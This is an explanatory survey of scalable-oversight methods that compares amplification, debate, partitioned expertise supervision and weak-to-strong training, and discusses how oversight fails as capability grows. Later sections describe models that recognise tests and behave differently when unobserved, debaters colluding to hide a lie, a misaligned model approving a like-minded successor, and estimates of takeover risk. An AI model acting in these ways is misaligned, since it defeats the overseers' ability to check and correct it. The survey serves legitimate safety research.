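In an interview with Filan (2021), Beth Barnes explained that amplification and debate use the same tree of questions. Amplification trains a model to imitate the whole tree, while debate follows one path down to something a person can check. To choose a holiday using amplification, H would ask copies of X about climates, flight prices and passport rules, then use all the answers. Two debaters might spend most of their time on the passport rules, if those decide between their destinations. Debate is also easier to test with people.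 Barnes pointed out that a tree of 30 questions needs 30 people if no one is allowed to see the whole context, whereas a debate needs three.

Debate and amplification should be about equally powerful in theory. PSPACE is the class of problems that optimal debate can settle. It can be defined equivalently by games of polynomial length, like debate, or by recursion of polynomial depth, like amplification.

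Who picks the subquestions matters in practice. In amplification, H picks them, and H′ learns to imitate H's choices. In debate, an opponent trained to win picks what to attack, which helps when a person would struggle to find the right question. Suppose the task is to choose the best of 1,024 destinations and a person can compare two at a time. In a debate, Alice names one, Bob names a better one if it exists, and the person compares them. Amplification would need a ten-round knockout tournament. Irving and colleagues note that amplification could gain the same advantage by training the questioner to expose inconsistencies in X's answers.

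Christiano and colleagues think the largest conceptual difference is who answers the subquestions. In amplification, independent copies of X answer them, whereas in debate the answers come from a debater trained to defend a particular answer to the main question. An independent copy has no incentive to misstate the passport rules to favour Bali, but it also has no incentive to look for mistakes elsewhere. In the protocol by Li and colleagues, Bob can object to an oversensitive way of splitting a claim, but in amplification H has to notice the problem without help.

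Irving and colleagues considered using a new pair of debaters at each step, so that none would have to defend an earlier debater's lie. But the human judge would then have to evaluate each statement separately, which may be harder than evaluating the whole debate.

Obfuscated arguments affect both debate and amplification, but amplification can produce one even when nobody is trying to deceive. In the comments on Barnes and Christiano's report, Barnes described the amplification equivalent as a decomposition that includes questions the model doesn't know how to answer. In the prime-number example, if X can't tell which range contains a factor and answers no for both, H will wrongly conclude that the number is prime. Barnes added that people can't always distinguish such a decomposition from a good one without unpacking all of it.

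*Synthesizing amplification and debate* proposes a training procedure that can move gradually between the two methods. Each debater is an amplified system, meaning a person with access to the model. Training rewards the model for winning and penalises it for differing from the amplified system's answers, and developers can change the relative weight of these two terms. After each argument, the amplified system decides whether the question has been answered well enough. If it always stops after the first argument, the procedure reduces to ordinary amplification.

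A commenter objected that the people in these amplified systems are not playing to win, which could change the model's best strategy. Suppose a model advises a rock-paper-scissors player who plays rock a third of the time when told to play paper. To make the player use each move equally often, the model must recommend paper half the time. Its best advice therefore differs from the player's best strategy, but amplification trains the model to match the amplified system. The proposal's author replied that the model and the amplified system should become nearly the same as training continues, which would mostly remove the conflict.

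### One diagnosis, divided two ways

Yin and colleagues write that partitioned expertise supervision may seem similar to iterated amplification "at a glance", but that they don't decompose the task.

Suppose a patient has swollen legs, numb feet and trouble breathing. Tests show thick heart walls, weak electrical signals from the heart, and a lot of protein in the urine. The patient has AL amyloidosis, in which abnormal cells in the bone marrow release antibody fragments that build up as deposits in other organs. The disease is hard to recognise because each organ's symptoms suggest a disease of that organ.

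With amplification, H might be a general doctor:

1. H asks one copy of X what could cause thick heart walls with weak electrical signals. It suggests deposits in the heart muscle, such as amyloid.
2. H asks a second copy what could put so much protein in the urine. It lists diabetes, several kidney diseases and amyloid.
3. H asks a third copy what could make the feet numb. It lists diabetes, a vitamin deficiency and amyloid.
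4. H notices that amyloid is in all three answers and asks a fourth copy whether the blood tests show where it comes from. It finds a high level of one antibody fragment, which points to the bone marrow.
5. H answers "AL amyloidosis", and X trains to give this answer from the patient's record alone.

If X could not yet answer the question about the heart, H would have to split it further, for example by asking separately what thickens the walls and what weakens the signals.

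With partitioned expertise supervision, the developers first list where the illness could have begun, say the heart, the kidneys, the nerves or the blood and bone marrow. They then follow these steps:

1. A computer picks one of the four specialists at random, here the cardiologist, who receives the whole record.
2. The developers ask whether the illness began in the heart. The cardiologist knows that thick heart muscle usually produces strong signals, so the weak ones suggest that something else has built up in the walls. The cardiologist answers no.
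3. The developers store the label "not a heart disease" and move on to the next patient.
4. They compare the label with the model's answer. If the model said "heart", it was wrong. If it gave any other answer, they still don't know whether it was right.

Nobody has diagnosed the patient or combined any partial answers. The cardiologist doesn't need to know about the bone marrow, and the developers never ask the other three specialists about this case.

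### An answer to one question, or a score over many

Amplification produces a complete answer that X can learn from, even if this patient is the only one. A single label of "not a heart disease" is much less informative. Suppose the model is right about 70% of patients and its mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong options. If its answer isn't the option the cardiologist ruled out, the chance that it is right rises only from 70% to 78%. Yin and colleagues therefore combine many such labels to estimate the model's accuracy, which can help people choose between agent designs.

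Amplification doesn't produce an accuracy estimate. It could diagnose 10,000 patients without giving the developers any idea how many diagnoses were right.

The two methods also get their knowledge from different sources. In amplification, most of the medical knowledge can come from X, so H gets more help as X improves. In partitioned expertise supervision, the knowledge comes from the specialists, who do not improve with the model. Their labels are therefore a more independent check, but the method is limited to questions that the specialists can answer together.

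### What happens to mistakes

A mistake in one subanswer can spoil the amplified diagnosis. X then learns from the wrong diagnosis and may repeat the mistake when it helps with later questions. H can prevent some of this by declining to answer. In the 2018 experiment, the program that stood in for H returned a question mark when the subanswers were inconsistent or inconclusive.

A specialist's mistake on one question doesn't affect the others. With four options and 900 rejections, one wrongly recorded match between the model's answer and a rejected option changes the estimated accuracy by only a third of a percentage point. But repeated mistakes do not average out. If specialists never accept a wrong option but reject the right one 5% of the time, the estimate for a model with 70% accuracy would be about 67%, however many rejections the developers collected.

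A mistake has a larger effect in amplification when the tree is deeper, and in partitioned expertise supervision when there are more options. Using the accuracy estimate to choose between agent designs can also let a specialist's mistakes affect the model's later behaviour, though less directly than training on a wrong answer does.

### What each method needs from the task

Amplification can handle open-ended questions, such as how to improve a transit system, and more material than a person could read. Christiano and colleagues give the example of finding the largest risks in a hundred-page design document. The human expert, H, might split this question without reading the whole document and look up small parts when needed. This works only if people can answer each smaller question from a small part of the material.

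Partitioned expertise supervision requires a list of options, each of which one specialist can judge. But each specialist sees the whole case, so the method can suit questions where the evidence is scattered and would be lost if the case were split up. The film reviews in Ought's experiment had scattered evidence like this, but the experiment's true-or-false claims did not divide into fields of expertise.

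Diagnosis can suit both methods, though the amyloidosis case is hard for both. In amplification, H might miss that the three organs have a common cause. In partitioned expertise supervision, a cardiologist might think the question is whether the heart is diseased and answer yes, even though the illness began elsewhere.

### Is sorting the options a mild decomposition?

In one sense, sorting the options by field splits the question. "Where did the illness begin?" becomes four yes-or-no questions, and if all four specialists answered correctly, the single yes would show where it began. In that sense the method is a tree with one level, and the developers pick one of its questions at random.

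This resembles Li and colleagues' debate protocol, in which Bob picks a subclaim at random. Suppose the model says that the illness began in the nerves, which implies that the neurologist would say yes and the other three specialists would say no. If the illness actually began in the blood, the neurologist would say no and the blood specialist would say yes, so two of the four would contradict the model. A randomly chosen specialist would expose the mistake half the time, or one time in eight if there were 16 fields. If the model's answer were right, specialists who answered correctly would never contradict it.

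But the split doesn't make the reasoning easier in the way amplification is meant to. The cardiologist must still consider the whole record and judge a possible final answer, and doing so doesn't help the other specialists. So Yin and colleagues are right to say they leave the task whole, although they do divide the set of answers.

The distinction is less clear if the options form a hierarchy, as Yin and colleagues suggest for software faults. Developers could first find the department responsible for a fault, then the team within it. Each answer would determine whom they asked next, so if the responsible department wrongly said no, they would search elsewhere. Errors could then accumulate from level to level, as they do in amplification.

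People can also divide up the possible answers while a model breaks the task into parts. Yin and colleagues describe their best ADAS design for medical abstracts as a two-stage decomposition, and say the complementary labels encouraged this structure. They did not run a search using true answers, which might have found a similar design.

### Joining the two

The simplest combination would use specialists to check amplification independently. The amplified system would diagnose many patients, and randomly chosen specialists would each rule one option in or out. A low score could reveal a systematic mistake in how H combines subanswers, which X's training would not expose. The check would cover only questions with a list of options, so developers would have to assume that performance on those questions was a good guide to performance on the rest.

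Specialists could also take H's place in parts of the tree, with a cardiologist answering the subquestions about the heart. Bowkis and colleagues point out that existing protocols assume one person can judge each subtask clearly and correctly, and they expect even experts to disagree about some subtasks. The assumption is still more plausible if that person knows the field. Even with specialists, someone would have to notice that amyloid appears in three separate answers.

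A third possibility is to let a specialist consult copies of X before judging an option. The cardiologist could ask about the kidney results instead of guessing what they mean. But if X was wrong about amyloid, its answers could mislead the cardiologist, whose label might then match X's mistake. X would look more accurate than it was, so the developers would need to give the specialists who score X help from another source. Yin and colleagues tested none of these combinations.

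## Combining the protocols, and what happens as the capability gap grows

Developers can both strengthen the supervisor and improve how the model generalises from weak supervision, because the two affect different parts of training. Debate, critiques or task decomposition can first improve the labels. A strong model then trains on those labels using weak-to-strong methods, which may correct some of the remaining mistakes.

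### Better labels for a stronger student

In one of Ansh's examples, a human rater compares two of a model's replies. Before choosing, the rater can ask the same model to criticise both. The rater then states how confident they are in the choice. Developers train a reward model either on the confident comparisons only, or on all of them with an extra term that rewards confident predictions, much like Burns and colleagues' confidence loss.

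Ansh's other example adapts iterated amplification. A person splits a task among copies of a weaker model, and a stronger model learns to imitate the combined answers. Developers add noise to these answers, hoping that the stronger model will learn something more robust than a simulation of the person and the weaker model. But it could still learn any systematic mistakes in the answers.

*Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (2024) uses debate to produce training labels. Two models take opposite sides on whether an answer to a science question is right. After several rounds, a weak model reads their final explanations and labels the answer, and a strong student trains on these labels. In *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), Hao Lang, Fei Huang and Yongbin Li applied a similar design to language tasks from OpenAI's original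 experiment. Their weak model learned from true labels with the strong model's debates as extra context, then labelled new examples for the strong model. They found that debate improved the final student, and that several weak models together made better use of the long arguments than one did.

The gains from the two methods need not add up. In the design by Lang, Huang and Li, the strong model helps produce the labels it later learns from, so the labels can contain its own misconceptions. Goel and colleagues found that students gain more from supervisors who are less like them, but help from the strong model makes the supervisor more like the student. Debate may also fail to remove the kind of error that students copy, for example if the judge tends to side with the more persuasive debater.

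Ansh also gives a practical reason why researchers had rarely combined the two families. A weak supervisor must be able to follow instructions to judge a debate, but OpenAI's smallest supervisor used only about as much computation as GPT-2, an early language model. This should be less of an obstacle now that small models are much more capable.

A commenter on Ansh's post suggests that a student unsure what its supervisor wants could devise new test cases that distinguish between the possibilities and are simple enough for the supervisor to label well. For example, if the student predicts that the supervisor will prefer a reply because of subtle flattery, it could use simpler questions to find out whether the supervisor values flattery or is being fooled by it. This works only if the student is already trying to find out what the supervisor values, which training on approval alone does not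 guarantee.

### Dividing the rating between people and models

Bridgers, Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose two ways to combine human and AI raters. In rater assistance, a person rates an output with help from an AI system, which might point out flaws or do part of the rating. In hybridisation, people and AI raters work separately, and for each item developers use the judgement they predict is more likely to be right, for instance based on the raters' confidence.

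Suppose an AI rater is confident about 700 of 1,000 answers and judges 95% of those correctly, but only 60% of the other 300. People judge 80% of each group correctly. The AI rater alone gets 845 right and people alone get 800. Using the AI rater for the first group and people for the second gets 905 right.

Under hybridisation, people cannot defer to the AI rater because they never see its opinion. Deference is a risk with assistance. In Recchia and colleagues' experiments, people became more confident in a model's answers even when those answers were wrong. However, hybridisation depends on knowing when the AI rater is unreliable. If the rater is confidently wrong about a kind of answer, no person will review those answers. As models improve, there may also be fewer items that people judge better than the AI rater does.

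Bridgers and colleagues argue that people will still have a role because they are the source of information about human values. A commenter objected that a capable enough AI system could predict what a committee of people would decide, so the committee would not need to meet. Bridgers and colleagues replied that developers would still need people to check whether the predictions were accurate, and that a model aware of its situation might behave differently in training and in use.

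### How oversight fails as the gap grows

Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treat oversight as a game between a weaker overseer and a stronger model. They measure each player's skill with Elo scores, the rating system used in chess, where only the difference between two scores matters:

P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400))

The capability gap is the model's score minus the overseer's. When the gap is zero, each side wins half the games, and when it is 400 points, the overseer wins one game in 11.

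A model has a score for general ability and a separate score for each oversight game. Its score in a game rises linearly with general ability between two thresholds. Below the lower threshold, the model is too weak to play the game, so a small improvement makes no difference. Above the upper threshold, it has mastered the game and further improvement no longer helps. The same difference in general ability can therefore matter a great deal in one game and very little in another.

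Engels and colleagues fitted such curves to four games and used them to study nested scalable oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. For a total gap of 400 points in general ability, they estimated success rates of 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia (a party game in which some players secretly work against the rest), 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. The estimated rates were lower still when the system to be overseen was stronger.

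Debate's lead partly depends on what counts as success in each game. A judge who guesses between two debaters is right half the time, whereas someone who guesses the location of a backdoor in a program will rarely find it. All four figures are also predictions from fitted curves, and real oversight need not follow the rules of any of these games.

### A chain of overseers

Adding intermediate models makes each step easier but creates more steps that can fail. Suppose checking is easier than deceiving, which gives each overseer a 400-point Elo advantage. If the total capability gap is 400 points, a single overseer succeeds half the time. With one intermediate model, each step covers 200 points and succeeds 76% of the time, so both steps succeed 58% of the time (0.76 × 0.76). The table extends this example, with equal steps throughout.

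| Number of steps | No head start, total gap 400, % | Head start 400, total gap 400, % | Head start 400, total gap 800, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 50 | 9 |
| 2 | 6 | 58 | 25 |
| 4 | 2 | 52 | 33 |
| 8 | 0.1 | 37 | 27 |

Without a head start, the overseer is more likely than not to lose each step, so adding steps lowers the success rate. With a head start, a few intermediate models raise the success rate, but too many lower it. Doubling the total capability gap reduces the best available success rate from 58% to 33%, even with more steps. Nested oversight therefore needs a large advantage for the overseer at every step, which debate and amplification are meant to provide.

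One failed step may also spoil all the later ones. If a model that is working against its developers passes its check, it becomes the overseer of the next model and can approve a successor like itself. Iterated amplification has a similar weakness, because copies of the current model help train the next version. Repeating a check would help if its failures were random, but an overseer that doesn't understand a trick will probably miss it every time.

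Longer debates might preserve some of the overseer's advantage. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* tested a judge weakened by turning off its written-out reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words. The judge's verdicts stayed more reliable during training when a critic answered the generator's first speech, and more reliable still when the generator could reply to the critic. Accuracy on held-out problems improved in the same order. The generator's reply had made no difference with the ordinary judge, which fits the earlier experiments in which extra rounds added little. But the weakened judge with a critic was still much less reliable than the ordinary judge with a critic, so debate only partly made up for the judge's weakness.

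### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell when it is being checked can behave well during the check and differently elsewhere, so it doesn't have to beat its overseer. None of the success rates above account for this.

OpenAI says its newer models can often tell when they are being tested (AIAIAI.FYI, *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers*, 2026). Models can recognise a test from unrealistic data or responses from simulated tools.

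This matters only if the model can tell tests from ordinary use. A model that suspected a test as often in ordinary use as in actual tests could not use its suspicion to decide when to misbehave, and might behave well everywhere as a precaution. But if a model can tell the difference, its good behaviour in a test is weak evidence of how it would behave when it believed no one was checking.

Developers also monitor models in use, typically by having one AI system review another's actions and written reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tracks the properties that make this monitoring possible when it tests models before release. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than they had expected (*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's *How AI systems are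 becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). Monitoring is therefore becoming less dependable while tests are also becoming less informative.

Easy-to-hard generalisation is among the protocols most exposed to this problem. People check the easy tasks and not the hard ones, so the model can tell from a task's difficulty whether anyone can catch a bad answer. Weak-to-strong generalisation has much the same problem, because developers choose a training method using tasks with known answers, then rely on it for tasks without them. A commenter on Ansh's post expects that no weak-to-strong method could pass a test against models built to undermine it, but that some methods for strengthening the supervisor could.

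Debate is less exposed if a second model can challenge every answer during deployment, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed. But two copies of a model could both stay silent about a lie if they recognised that no person would check it. Iterated amplification has no such challenger, and its trained model answers directly once deployed, without subquestions that a person could inspect.

Partitioned expertise supervision can avoid much of the problem if developers pick real cases at random after the model has answered them. The specialists don't need to see the answer, and nothing in the case reveals that anyone will check it. If developers check 1% of answers and a model gives 300 deliberately wrong ones, there is a 95% chance that they will check at least one of those. The specialists must still be able to expose the wrong answer, and a single rejection often isn't enough to do that. Random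 checks also offer little protection against a model that needs to misbehave only once.

### Yudkowsky and Irving on whether alignment is within reach

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Geoffrey Irving argued about scalable oversight for 90 minutes at the ILIAD III conference in August 2026. Irving, one of the inventors of debate, is now chief scientist of Resolution, which researches how to align superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). They began by taking turns to state beliefs that the other might reject. According to *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), Yudkowsky said that aligning superintelligence was probably beyond current human institutions and any similar to them. Irving signalled strong disagreement.

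*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), which Yudkowsky co-wrote, sets out his wider case. It argues that AI progress will not stop at human level, that superhuman AI will very likely pursue goals, and that those goals will very likely be the wrong ones. It says that building such systems with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. It notes that Go programs went from never beating a human professional to never losing to one within about a year. If general AI passed through the human range that quickly, developers would have little time to check each model before relying on it to oversee the next. Yudkowsky's earlier objection to amplification, about well-meaning people who don't understand the whole system, would also apply to such a chain of overseers.

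Irving partly agrees with this, even though he raised his hand. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that AI companies were relying too much on good behaviour carrying over from current models to superintelligent ones. All the evidence comes from models at or below human level, and he expects some kind of abrupt change beyond that level. His example was Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot trained to answer factual questions without making racist remarks. When the team also trained it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems. More capable models may generalise better, but Irving doesn't think developers should count on it.

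He also said that no current scalable oversight method definitely works at scale, and that nobody can yet prove that one would, even in a simplified mathematical model. People can debate for hours, but current models can sustain only a couple of turns of argument before their accuracy drops sharply. Experiments with these models therefore can't show what would happen in long debates between superintelligent ones. This is another reason to be cautious about the finding that replies add little.

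Irving proposes studying the obstacles before they appear in the most advanced models. Researchers can build a mathematical model of a superintelligent debater, or design a small experiment around one expected failure, and then see which training methods still work. They could pass those methods on to AI companies to test at full scale. He thinks the companies' own mixture of oversight, character training and monitoring could work, although he knows of no strong argument that it will.

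The history of obfuscated arguments supports both men. Barnes found the problem in debates between people, years before language models could debate well, which is the kind of early warning Irving hopes to produce. But Irving says there is still no good solution, even after the work he co-wrote on prover-estimator debate. Finding obstacles early is useful only if researchers have enough time to overcome them, and Irving thinks AI companies should already have slowed down.

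### Christiano's view in November 2026

Paul Christiano proposed iterated amplification and helped to invent debate. In an interview published as *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if development did not slow. He considered the risk of an AI takeover in that period closer to 10% than to 1%. He had recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking as a private citizen.

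In Patel's summary, Christiano expects fixing reward hacks and building better graders to help for the next few generations of models. He gives no single current approach better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. The hope is that AI systems will work out a solution themselves while rapidly improving one another. People would then have to judge alignment research they could not have produced, probably with help from the systems whose alignment is in question.

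Even if each approach is unlikely to work alone, a combination of them may still have good odds. But approaches that share a weakness would tend to fail together, just as safety tests that rely on the same assumption do. A model that recognises when it is being tested might defeat several approaches at once.
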